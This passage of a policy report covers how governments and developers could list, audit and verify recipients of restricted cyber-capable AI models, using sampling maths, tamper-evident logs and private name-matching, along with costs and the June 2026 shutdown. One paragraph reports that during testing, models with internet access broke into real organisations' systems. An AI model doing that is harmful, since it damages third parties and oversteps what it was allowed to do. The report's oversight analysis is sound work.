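An authority could count anyone who can prompt a restricted model or see its raw output as a recipient, and list only the number of other customers under the contractor or product that serves them. By this test, a company that uses Mythos only through Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, would not be a recipient. A British intelligence agency would be a recipient if it had its own login at the AI Security Institute, but not if it only received the institute's written findings. The test is less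 suitable if the government is concerned about the findings themselves, because a detailed report of unrepaired flaws is dangerous no matter who wrote the prompt.

Developers also have to check whether each approved customer's access is active, since approval often does not turn it on. OpenAI leaves its Daybreak controls off until the customer's administrator enables them. Anthropic turns access on automatically for individual and small-team plans, but administrators of Enterprise and Console accounts must assign it. Mythos reaches customers on cloud platforms about five business days after approval.

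Access can also lapse without anyone revoking it. If a Console customer exceeds the seat limit for Red Team (75 people) or Specialized Access (25 people), all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. An account may also still work after the developer has decided to close it, since OpenAI's guidance mentions old set-ups whose removal is still pending. The list should therefore show what access the system permits at the cut-off, not the last decision on file.

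Press accounts of the White House's list of 111 show how easily these categories are confused. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) relayed the Washington Post's report but described organisations that were only "slated" to receive Mythos as already "granted early access".

### A worked example

The following example is invented. Only the number 111 comes from the White House episode, and the other figures are not evidence about Anthropic's actual list.

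A developer has approval for 111 named organisations. Three months later, an authority asks how many recipients are active. The two sides agree to count legal entities that can use the model directly at midnight on 30 September.

| Adjustment | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the approved list | | 111 |
| Remove second entries for companies already listed | −6 | 105 |
| Replace four corporate groups with the 12 subsidiaries that hold the contracts | −4 + 12 | 113 |
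| Remove three resellers that do not use the model themselves | −3 | 110 |
| Add the resellers' 14 customers, five of which are already on the list | +14 − 5 | 119 |
| Add two outside evaluators with research agreements | +2 | 121 |
| Remove organisations that have not activated their access | −23 | 98 |
| Remove organisations whose access the developer has revoked | −2 | 96 |

The developer has 96 active recipients. If the 25 inactive and revoked organisations all came from the original list, 73 of the active recipients appear on that list under their own names. The other 23 are the 12 subsidiaries, nine of the resellers' customers and the two evaluators.

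Almost a quarter of the 96 active recipients were never named to the government. An official who compared only the totals would miss this, and might conclude that the developer had been cautious because the government had approved 111 recipients. The 12 subsidiaries may be harmless, if everyone understood that approval of a group covered its members. The resellers' nine customers are a more serious problem, because officials may not have known who they were. Authorities should therefore compare lists name by name and specify in each approval whether it covers affiliates and resellers' customers.

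Staff also have to merge each company's entries before deciding whether it is active. Suppose one of the five customers already on the list had never activated its direct account but used the model every day through a reseller. If staff removed inactive names first and then left out the reseller's entry as a duplicate, the list would omit an active user.

Counting the same 96 recipients by corporate group or by account gives a different total. The 12 subsidiaries belong to four parent companies, so there are 88 corporate groups if no other recipients share an owner. If 30 of the 96 recipients have two accounts and the rest have one, there are 126 accounts. A developer could therefore announce "126 organisations" while an official counts 88, even though both are describing the same access.

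### Why a list goes out of date

When an administrator enables Daybreak for a new group of colleagues, the change takes effect in about 10 minutes, or about 15 for an API project. Anthropic lets approved customers add people within their tier's limits and link more cloud accounts without applying again. It aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Where Anthropic still permits API keys, it requires customers to replace them at least every seven days, so a list of individual keys would be out of date within a week.

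A company's ownership can change while its accounts stay the same. When Constantin reported that Dragos still had Mythos Preview, the consulting firm Accenture was buying Dragos. If the purchase went through, the *owners* field in Dragos's entry would be wrong until someone updated it.

Many users can lose access at once when a deadline passes. OpenAI required individual members of its cyber programme to adopt hardware security keys or return to standard access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the deadline as 1 September 2026, while OpenAI now gives it as 1 October. Anyone who misses the deadline should come off the active list that day. OpenAI will also remove an older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, from its API on 1 February 2027, so each entry for API access to that model will need an end date.

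Small weekly changes can make an access list out of date within a month. If the invented developer added five recipients each week and lost three of its original 96, it would have 104 active recipients after four weeks. A list from the start of the month would omit 20 of them, or 19%, and would still include 12 organisations that had left.

### Periodic reports and live registers

A government could ask for a periodic report, such as a signed monthly list, or for a register that the developer updates whenever access changes.

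A periodic report is simpler. Staff have time to reconcile their records, an officer can take responsibility for a fixed document, and officials can compare one month with the next. The report should cover the whole period and not just its last day, because otherwise it would omit a recipient that got access on the 3rd and lost it on the 27th.

The main weakness of monthly reports is delay. In June, only ten days passed between Anthropic's announcement of its expansion and the Commerce Department's order. If Anthropic had been filing accurate monthly reports, the latest would have covered May and omitted organisations that gained access in early June. The next would not have been due until the dispute was well under way, too late to help.

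A live register would have shown the additions as they happened, and developers already record some of the necessary events. OpenAI has event types for the submission of a trusted-access application, the start of a business verification, and the creation of an API key. A developer could feed such events into a register automatically. But most of them wouldn't interest a government, and an official who received a notice each time a customer created a key might easily miss the one that mattered. Automatic updates also reach the register before anyone has reconciled them, so the same company might briefly appear as two recipients, or a customer moving between accounts might look like a new one.

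A combination would work better than either alone. The developer would keep the live register itself and send the authority a signed report each month. Between reports, it would promptly notify the authority, perhaps within one working day, of a new recipient, a change of owner, a move to a less restricted tier or a revocation. Routine changes, such as new keys and extra seats, would wait for the monthly report. A programme with a hundred or so recipients would probably generate a few notices a week. If a programme also admits individual researchers and so has thousands of recipients, the authority might want prompt notice only for the highest tiers.

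Developers should record each change to the access register as a new dated entry and never overwrite old ones. An investigator is likely to ask who had access on the day of an attack, months after some of those recipients have left, changed owners or moved to a newer model.

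## How can an access list be checked, and what does it miss?

An auditor can check an access list by picking recipients from it and looking for proof that they are real and have the access recorded. The auditor can also pick sessions (single periods of use by one account) from the access log and look for each user on the list. Only this second check can show that a name is missing. A list that passes both checks can still include a company whose foreign ties worry the government, or an account that an outsider is using.

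### False entries and missing entries

Auditors test a record for *existence*, meaning its entries are real, and *completeness*, meaning no entries are missing. To test the existence of recorded sales, an auditor picks some from the books and looks for the matching delivery notes. To test completeness, the auditor picks delivery notes from the warehouse and looks for the matching sales in the books.

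Suppose the hypothetical developer lists 96 active recipients but leaves out a 97th. An auditor could phone all 96 and inspect their contracts without discovering the omission, because no sample drawn from the list, however large, can include a recipient who isn't on it.

The auditor therefore needs a record that the missing recipient created by using the model. For a model on the developer's servers, that record is the access log. The check has four steps:

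1. Obtain the log for the whole period, including any logs that cloud platforms keep.
2. Draw sessions from it at random.
3. Trace each session to an account, and the account to the company that holds the contract.
4. Look for that company on the list as it stood on the day of the session.

The developer has to explain any session that can't be matched to an entry on the access list. Matching sessions to the list doesn't work for copies of a model's weights outside the developer's control.

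### How many sessions to check

Suppose that 0.5% of all sessions belong to one unlisted recipient. A session drawn at random then has a 99.5% chance of belonging to somebody else, and the chance that *n* independent draws all miss the unlisted recipient is 0.995ⁿ. An auditor who wants that chance to be at most 5% needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.995) ≈ 598

so about 600 sessions give a 95% chance of catching at least one. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the share. For a large log, the total number of sessions hardly matters.

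| Unlisted recipient's share of sessions | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 9,209 |

If all 600 sampled sessions lead to listed recipients, the auditor can be 95% confident that unlisted recipients account for less than about 0.5% of use. In a programme with a million sessions, they could still account for nearly 5,000. The method is least likely to catch light users, who can do as much harm as heavy ones. Someone who opened the model ten times to examine one bank's software would have a 0.6% chance of appearing in a sample of 600 from that million.

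A developer can use a computer to compare every account number in the log with the access list. This finds every account that has no entry, including rarely used ones that a sample could miss. Sampling is still useful for questions that take a person's time, such as whether the company named on an account is really the one using it.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The figure of 600 is based on the auditor drawing each session independently from the whole log, with every session equally likely to be chosen. Auditors may want to sample blocks of sessions instead, because developers often store logs by day or platform. This can make the test unreliable if an unlisted recipient uses the model in bursts.

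Suppose the recipient's 0.5% of a 90-day quarter's sessions all fall on five days, and traffic is otherwise even. If an auditor picks six days at random and checks 100 sessions from each, the chance of picking any of the five active days is only about 30%. If the auditor does pick one, discovery is almost certain, because the recipient accounts for 9% of that day's sessions. The overall chance of detection is therefore about 30%, compared with 95% if the auditor draws the same number of sessions individually at random from the whole quarter.

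The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every sampled session that belongs to an unlisted user. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the effective share falls to 0.25% and the required sample doubles to about 1,200. If these sessions look exactly like those of a listed company, no sample is large enough to detect them.

Finally, the log has to be complete. If a cloud platform keeps its own log and the developer leaves it out, that platform's customers cannot be selected. An auditor can look for this gap by comparing the amount of text in the logs with the amount the model's servers processed, or with the amount the cloud platforms billed for.

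A review that Anthropic carried out for another purpose illustrates how hard rare events are to find. In July 2026 the company searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, looking for break-ins to real organisations' systems. It found six such runs, which made up three incidents, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A random sample of 600 runs would have had about a 2.5% chance of including any of the six. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that by September the company had found a fourth incident after scanning about 481 million transcripts. The same outside partner had built all four tests involved, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026).

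Those searches concerned what models did, while an access check concerns who used them. But the searches show that a developer can miss a case the first time, even with full access to its own records and strong reasons to search carefully. Either the July search did not cover the right records, or it did and the developer failed to recognise the incident.

Limits on data retention, such as those under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, need not prevent a test of whether an access list is complete. The test requires only the account, time and origin of each request, which a developer could keep after deleting the rest. The text of the requests matters if an auditor later finds a suspicious session and wants to know whose work it was. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the auditor would probably have to ask the customer.

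### SK Telecom's links to China

SK Telecom was a legitimate recipient until the White House had Anthropic revoke its access, and before then it would have passed both kinds of audit test. The question in its case was whether a known recipient with alleged ties to China should have had access at all.

In 2024 the carrier earned only about $1.9 million in China and employed seven people there, according to its annual report, which Tom's Hardware cites. Its parent, SK Group, has extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors, energy and other industries.

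SK Telecom also formed a joint venture, UNISK, with the Chinese state-owned carrier China Unicom in 2004. In 2006 it bought $1 billion of China Unicom bonds, which it converted into a stake of roughly 6.6% and sold in 2009 for $1.3 billion. SK Telecom still listed an investment of about $17 million in UNISK in a 2025 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Press accounts differ even on who owned the China Unicom stake, which The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* attributes to SK Group and Tom's Hardware attributes to SK Telecom itself.

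The South Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun (경향신문) reported in *미, 앤트로픽 AI 수출 통제 이유로 K통신사 거론 촉각* that SK Telecom said it could not easily verify claims from anonymous officials, but that the alleged link to China was "not true at all" (in translation). The report also gives another possible reason for suspicion, since all three of the country's big carriers reportedly use equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in their fixed-line networks. The other two carriers, KT and LG Uplus, said the matter did not concern them, and LG Uplus added that it had never applied for Mythos.

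Nothing in these accounts contradicts SK Telecom's denial if the company meant that no Chinese owner controls it, but its own filings contradict the denial if it meant that it has no Chinese business of any kind. The officials have not said which tie worried them, so their claim cannot be tested either.

"Linked to China" could refer to a company's owners, investments, revenue, suppliers or staff, and whether SK Telecom qualifies depends on which one an official picks. Its link through revenue is negligible, but its link through past investment was once worth more than a billion dollars. A test based on the parent's business would also have applied to the chipmaker SK hynix, whose access drew no reported objection. A test based on Huawei equipment would apply to many telephone companies around the world. Officials may have had intelligence that distinguished SK Telecom from these companies,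 but they have not published any.

### Ownership thresholds

Ownership is the easiest of these links to turn into a rule. But the public facts about SK Telecom mostly concern Korean investment in Chinese businesses, and ownership rules usually apply to investment in the other direction.

The most relevant US rule is the Commerce Department's *affiliates rule*, also known as the 50% rule. Commerce keeps lists, chiefly the Entity List, of foreign companies and other organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains that Commerce traditionally applied a listing only to the named party and any parts of it that were not "legally distinct", such as a branch office. A listed company could therefore set up a subsidiary under a new name and buy through it.

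In September 2025, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, Commerce extended the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own 50% or more of. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* sets out how to apply the test:

- **Stakes add up.** If one listed company owns 30% of a business and another owns 20%, the rule covers it.
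- **Coverage passes down the chain.** If a listed company owns half of a second company, and the second owns half of a third, the rule covers the third as well, although the listed company's indirect share is only 25%.
- **Control is not enough.** A listed company that appoints most of the board but holds 49% of the shares does not trigger the rule, though an exporter would be wise to look more closely.
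- **US companies are exempt.** A firm in Texas that a listed Chinese company wholly owns is outside the rule.

An exporter that knows a customer may have a listed owner has to work out what percentage of the customer that owner holds. If it cannot, it may need a licence before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026).

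The rule is not in force in December 2026. Commerce suspended it in November 2025 for one year as part of a trade truce with China, and last month extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that the rule will return after that date unless the department acts again. Lawyers seem to disagree about whether the duty to investigate ownership survives during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that it does. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) also suspends the rule's changes to the part of the regulations that contains guidance on investigating ownership, which suggests that this duty is suspended too. The general duty not to ignore warning signs about a customer predates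 the rule and still applies.

Other US rules use lower thresholds because they serve other purposes. Under a Treasury Department rule, banks identify each person who owns 25% or more of a corporate customer, plus one person who controls it. Defence contractors that want a security clearance have long had to use Standard Form 328 to disclose foreign shareholdings of 5% or more and their own holdings of 10% or more in foreign businesses. The table applies each threshold as if a developer had used it to look for Chinese ties.

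| Test | What it catches | SK Telecom on the public facts |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's older standard | A listed party or its branch | No reported match |
| Affiliates rule, suspended | A foreign company in which listed parties hold 50% or more | No reported match |
| Bank customer rule | Any person with 25% or more, and one person in control | Would identify major owners without judging their ties |
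| Clearance form, adapted to China | Chinese holdings of 5% or more in the company, or its own holdings of 10% or more in Chinese businesses | Could catch UNISK; would have missed the 6.6% stake in China Unicom |

Based on public information, no version of the affiliates rule would have flagged SK Telecom. If the government wants developers to reject companies like it, lowering the ownership threshold probably won't be enough. The government would need to tell developers which kinds of business with China are grounds for refusal, or name the companies to avoid. A low threshold could also flag too many large public companies, which often have small shareholders from many countries. It would be better to use the 25% or 5% level to decide which recipients to examine more closely, and to base any refusal on what the developer finds.

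### The unauthorised use of Mythos in April 2026

A small group in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview without permission on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported this on 21 April, after the group showed it screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. The group had used the model regularly for those two weeks and reportedly still had access.

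Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the company had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. The access lasted at least two weeks, but its end date is not public, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation.

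The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos, but the evidence about what the group did with it is weaker. Bloomberg's source said the group had avoided cybersecurity work, reportedly to escape notice, and also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic could check the claim about cybersecurity work against its records of the group's requests, if it still had them.

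David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, was not surprised. He estimated that thousands of people had access through the 40 or so organisations in the programme, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A list of the organisations would therefore have given little idea of how many people might lend, lose or misuse a login. Lindner also concluded that if an online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for this, and the forum's success shows only that the restriction failed once.

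Even a completeness test might have missed the group, because a session that arrives through a vendor's environment can look like the vendor's own. To find the group, someone would have had to ask the vendor whether its staff recognised particular sessions. If five intruders were active among 2,000 users and everyone used the model equally, the intruders would account for 0.25% of sessions. The vendor and the other recipients would have to check about 1,200 sessions between them for a 95% chance of finding one that belonged to an intruder.

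The White House later suspected that a China-linked group had gained access, and the April case also makes that suspicion harder to interpret. Semafor could not at first establish which group it was or how it got access, so the group could have been an approved recipient or an intruder.

### Shared accounts and resale

Most account sharing is probably harmless. If two analysts at a bank share a login, it is harder to tell who did what, but the bank is still the recipient, so the access list is still correct. The list becomes wrong when the second user works for somebody else, as when a contractor lends a login to a client or a former employee keeps one.

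A developer can look for accounts that are active in two distant cities at once, at all hours, or far more than their number of users would suggest. The developer should treat these signs as reasons to ask questions, because they have innocent explanations. For example, a company's network may route traffic through another country, and a software agent can work all night. OpenAI's approved networks and hardware keys make it harder to lend accounts casually, but they do little to stop a recipient that wants to share access.

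Resale is the most difficult case. A company can build a service that takes requests from its own customers and passes them to the restricted model. The developer then sees one approved account on one approved network, and the customers appear only in the reseller's records. The completeness test has to be repeated on those records by tracing a sample of entries from the reseller's log to its customer list. If the reseller keeps no log, the developer cannot complete the check and should note the gap in its submission to the authority.

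An auditor can check an access list by asking recipients about their sessions, much as financial auditors ask a company's bank to confirm a balance. The auditor would send each recipient the dates and times of a few of its sessions and ask which employee or service ran them. This would give recipients a good chance of discovering stolen logins. A recipient that was secretly reselling access could lie, so the auditor would also need to inspect the systems of the few recipients that caused the most concern.

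### Who could do the checking

Only the developer can check everything on its own servers cheaply and every day. It can automatically match all accounts to the list and close any that are not on it. But it has the strongest interest in a clean result, particularly when a government has threatened to withdraw its product. In April, the public learned of the unauthorised use from a journalist, and Anthropic's statement does not show whether the company already knew.

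An outside auditor has less reason than the developer to overlook a gap, although the developer would normally choose and pay the firm. The auditor needs to draw the sample from the original logs. If the developer selects the sessions or supplies a log it has already cleaned, the test mostly shows how confident the developer is in its own list. The auditor would also need permission to inspect logs at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which the developer's contracts with those companies may not allow. Even then, a private firm cannot know that an ordinary-looking company is a front for a foreign intelligence service.

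A government may know this, which is its main advantage as a checker. With direct access to the logs, it could also look for users it already suspects without naming them to the developer. Its weakness is that its own agencies are recipients, so officials checking the logs would also be checking their colleagues' use. They would also see far more about the other recipients' security work than they need to find a missing name.

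It would be sensible for the developer to match every account, an outside auditor to test the result by sampling, and the government to supply names or warnings that only it has. The auditor could tell the authority how many sessions it tested, how many it failed to trace and which logs it could not reach, without handing over the logs. This would still depend on the developer not altering a log before the auditor arrives, and on the developer and the government finding a way to compare names that each wants to keep secret, both problems that cryptographers have worked on.

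### Logs that nobody can quietly alter

In a *tamper-evident log*, later changes leave a trace. A computer calculates a short fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint represents the whole log. If the developer gives that fingerprint to an auditor every evening and later deletes or changes an entry, the fingerprints will not match. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about who used the model.

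Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, computer scientists at Rice University, built a practical tamper-evident log in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They tested it on 80 million entries from real logs. The system could prove that an entry was in the log with about 3 kilobytes of data, where an older method might have needed 800 megabytes. It processed 1,750 entries a second on a single processor core, which would probably be enough for a restricted programme of a few hundred recipients if each session made one entry.

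The best evidence that such logs work at scale comes from the web. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates that browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, they record these certificates in public tamper-evident logs. In September 2015, Google discovered from the logs that one authority, Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec audited itself and reported 23 improper test certificates, but Google then found more in the logs within minutes. After a second audit, Symantec reported another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

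Symantec's experience resembles the problem of a recipient missing from an access list. The company searched its own records with its reputation at stake, and its first count was still far too low. Outsiders could correct the count because they had a record that Symantec did not control.

A tamper-evident log does not reveal access that the developer never recorded. Google mostly solved this problem for web certificates in 2018, when Chrome began rejecting new ones that lacked proof of logging. A model's servers could similarly refuse to answer a request until the log had accepted an entry for it. An auditor would then have to check the servers' software, which is less work than checking every session but takes more technical skill.

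### Comparing names in private

A government might have a secret list of companies it distrusts, and a developer might not want to hand over its access list. *Private set intersection* lets them compare the lists by scrambling the names on each side so that matches can still be found. One or both sides learn which names appear on both lists, and nothing about the other names except roughly how many there are.

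Google has used a closely related method to check passwords. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (2019), by Kurt Thomas and colleagues, describes a browser extension that compared people's logins with a database of about 4 billion leaked ones without revealing the logins to Google. In its first month, nearly 670,000 people used it, and it flagged about 1.5% of more than 21 million logins. Checking a few hundred recipients against even a very long government list would be a much smaller task.

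The names are a bigger problem than the computing. The method finds only exact matches, so it would count "SK Telecom" and "SK Telecom Co., Ltd." as different companies. Both sides would have to use registration numbers, and the government would have to include subsidiaries. The government could also cheat by submitting every company it could think of, which would reveal most of the access list. A limit on the number of names, enforced by an auditor, would reduce that risk.

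The developer could cheat too, by leaving a recipient out of the comparison. To rule this out, it could first give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of its full list and then prove that it had used the same list. It could do this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a developer could also use one to prove that every account in a tamper-evident log belongs to an entry on the list, while keeping both the log and the list secret. The proof would cover only accounts, so it would not detect someone using a borrowed login. No developer or government appears to have announced a trial of any of these methods on an access list.

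## What does the work cost developers and their partners?

Naming the recipients of a restricted model costs a developer little. Based on figures the US Commerce Department published in 2024 for similar duties, a programme with 150 recipients might take roughly 100 to 1,900 hours of staff time a year, or about $14,000 to $280,000. A developer can lose much more while officials review the names, if they refuse some of them, or if it has to switch the model off because it cannot obey an order in time. Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, mainly because the government's order depended on users' nationality, which a list of organisations does not show.

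### Official estimates from 2024

No developer or agency appears to have published the cost of preparing an access list. The closest official figures are the predicted costs of two rules that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but does not appear to have finalised.

The first proposal, from January 2024, would have made companies that rent out computing power over the internet verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models with potential for cyberattacks. Commerce estimated that the work would take:

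- 20 minutes on average to identify and verify a customer and keep the record;
- two weeks of a manager's time to design the procedure;
- half a week to two weeks of a manager's time, plus two or three days of a lawyer's, for each later update;
- eight to 24 hours to review the past year and submit an annual certification.

Commerce expected the rule to cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide largely because the department did not know how many companies resold cloud services. Its low estimate covered 25 providers, at an average of about $10,800 each, and its high estimate covered 1,837, at about $93,500 each.

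The second proposal, which the Federal Register (2024) published in September, would have required developers of the most powerful models to report every quarter to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS would have asked about training, security, safety tests and who possessed the models' weights. It estimated the work would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year and thought between zero and 15 companies were large enough to be covered. Each company would spend an average of about 333 hours a year if there were 15, or 1,000 if there were five.

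CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, objected that quarterly reports would be too burdensome and asked for one or two a year. It also wanted companies to have 60 days to answer follow-up questions, twice as long as BIS had proposed.

The September proposal and the January proposal's duty to report AI training both came from President Biden's 2023 AI order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The January proposal's identity checks had a separate basis in an earlier order about cyberattacks, so the revocation did not by itself end them.

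### A cost range for 150 recipients

The two cases below adapt the January figures to a developer with 150 recipients. In the low case, the developer has already vetted its recipients, keeps good records and submits one signed list a year. In the high case, it starts from nothing and submits a list every month. Staff time costs $150 an hour in both cases, an assumed average for managers and lawyers that includes benefits and overhead.

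| Task | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Design the procedure | 0 hours (it already exists) | 80 hours |
| Check the recipients | 50 hours (20 minutes each) | 1,200 hours (8 hours each) |
| Update the procedure | 36 hours (once) | 312 hours (three times) |
| Prepare signed lists | 8 hours (one list) | 288 hours (12 lists, 24 hours each) |
| **Total** | **94 hours, $14,100** | **1,880 hours, $282,000** |

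The least certain number is the eight hours per recipient in the high case. It is an assumption, not a Commerce figure, and covers the time needed to trace owners, match accounts and contact resellers. These hours make up almost two-thirds of the high total, so halving them would cut the total to 1,280 hours, or $192,000. The high case also assumes that every monthly list takes as long as Commerce's slowest annual certification, though staff would probably get faster with practice.

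At the same hourly rate, the September proposal's 333 hours would cost a developer about $50,000, which is well inside the range. This is only a rough check, because BIS wanted to know about training and security, which are harder to describe than a customer's name.

The range excludes outside auditors, software for a live register and the recipients' own time. If each recipient spent two to 20 hours confirming its legal entities, owners and users, all 150 would spend a total of 300 to 3,000 hours, possibly more than the developer, but the time would cost each recipient only $300 to $3,000. An agency that needed approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act would have to publish its own estimate, which would give developers a firmer figure to challenge.

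### Waiting for officials

How much work a delay holds up depends on whether the recipients could otherwise have started. Officials spent at most 13 days reviewing OpenAI's customers for GPT-5.6 one by one. If 150 recipients had been ready to start and had each waited 13 days, they would have lost 1,950 days of use in total. That could postpone a lot of security work, since one Booz Allen analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in twelve days.

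Some of this waiting would happen anyway while the developer ran its own security checks, and officials could review the names during that time without delaying anyone. A review causes more delay when it starts after the developer's checks finish, or when nobody knows which office has to agree.

Government agencies also had to wait. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, reported on 10 June that agencies' technology leaders had no clear direction from the White House on how to get Mythos and use it on their networks. This delay came from the government's failure to instruct its own departments, so more information about Anthropic's customers would not have helped.

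### Recipients who are refused or leave

When the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations in the spring, Anthropic lost potential users and the organisations lost a tool for finding their own flaws. Hindustan Times reported that officials doubted Anthropic had enough computing power to serve all of the organisations well. If the officials were right, Anthropic's loss may have been small.

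Revoking access is more disruptive than refusing it, because the recipient may have begun to rely on the model. SK Telecom, for example, also had to deny public allegations of ties to China. The developer has to close the accounts and deal with a partner that, as far as anyone has reported, did nothing wrong.

No recipient has publicly said that it withdrew from a restricted programme because a government wanted its name, but some customers do dislike record-keeping. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers". Those customers were worried about their requests and the model's answers, which are more sensitive than their names. A demand for names alone should therefore drive away fewer customers, unless they expect the government to ask for more later.

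Foreign customers have another reason to leave because the US government might cut them off. After the June order, the European Commission said it underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call". Cohere competes with Anthropic and would gain if customers left for fear of being cut off. The concern is still reasonable, because such an order can cut off a foreign company even if it is honest about who it is.

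### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic had little time to prepare for the order of 12 June. Accounts agree that it was given roughly 90 minutes but disagree about when that period began. According to Outlook Business, Anthropic said it had that long to comply with the directive. Demir (2026) relays an earlier account from Axios, in which officials contacted the company at 1 pm Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models or face licensing restrictions. The Commerce Department's letter followed at about 5:30 pm.

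The Axios account is more specific. If it is right, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models from everyone, not to sort users by nationality. Nearly three hours passed between that deadline and the letter, but no one has reported that officials warned Anthropic during that time that the restriction would depend on citizenship. In both accounts the company had a few hours at most. By contrast, Commerce's January 2024 proposal would have given cloud providers a year to build a programme for identifying their customers (Mondaq, 2024).

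Anthropic wrote in its statement that it had to disable both models for all customers "to ensure compliance", but did not explain why it could not block only foreign nationals. According to Outlook Business, the company said it could not immediately separate the affected users. That is plausible, especially for Fable 5, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's congressional research brief, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. How long users went without a model depended on which model they used and whether the government had listed them.

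| Users | Model | Time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco and Dragos | Mythos Preview | None reported |
| US institutions in Annex A | Mythos 5 | At least 14 days |
| General customers | Fable 5 | About 19 days, until 1 July |
| Other Glasswing partners | Mythos 5 | More than 18 days |

Anthropic does not appear to have published a figure for lost sales. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so customers had had little time to build products around it, and Anthropic's other models still worked. The same shutdown a year after launch would probably have done far more damage. Michael Semick, a Seattle entrepreneur who was using Fable to write software for a marketing start-up, told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Spokesman-Review, that losing it would slow his business but not stop it.

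Losing Mythos 5 mattered because its users were defending important systems. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the administration to lift the order, arguing that it could help US adversaries more than it hurt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026). Their argument is stronger if attackers already had comparable tools than if the models would have given foreign intelligence services something new, as officials feared.

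The shutdown could also have affected Anthropic's value. A recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion, and it was preparing to go public. Fortune (2026) suggested the day after the order that investors might become less enthusiastic if the government kept singling out Anthropic's models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described a lasting risk that officials could turn the models off again whenever they saw fit. No one has shown that the order lowered the company's value, but even a 0.1% fall would be $965 million, more than 3,000 times the high estimate for preparing an access list.

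### Who kept Mythos Preview

Cisco and Dragos, the two companies known to have kept access, are American. The organisation known to have lost out is the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which had been invited to join Glasswing but had not yet received the model. Anthropic told ENISA on a Friday, apparently the day of the order, that it would no longer get access. Outlook Business, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, adds that it was not clear how Anthropic was deciding which Glasswing members could continue.

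Constantin thinks the pattern follows the export rule. That explains why a European agency did worse than two American companies, but not why Cisco could keep the model for a workforce that almost certainly includes foreign nationals. If the order covered Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had to block those employees or stop the service.

The order may not have covered Mythos Preview. The letter, as quoted in the Harvard Law Review essay, required a licence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by name. On that reading, Cisco and Dragos could continue as before, and nothing in the quoted text prevented Anthropic from admitting ENISA. Anthropic may instead have kept ENISA out because it thought adding a foreign government body was unwise while it was negotiating with Washington, or because officials informally asked it to.

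### Why nationality is hard to check

Because the order covered foreign nationals of every country, Anthropic needed to know only whether each user was a "US person", which export rules define to include citizens, permanent residents and some others, such as refugees. But the records that AI companies usually keep do not show even this.

An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship. A payment card or a company email address shows even less. For its cyber programme, Anthropic checks the photo ID of the administrator who applies, but not of the hundreds of colleagues who may later use the account. A driving licence would not establish anyone's citizenship, because foreign nationals can hold one.

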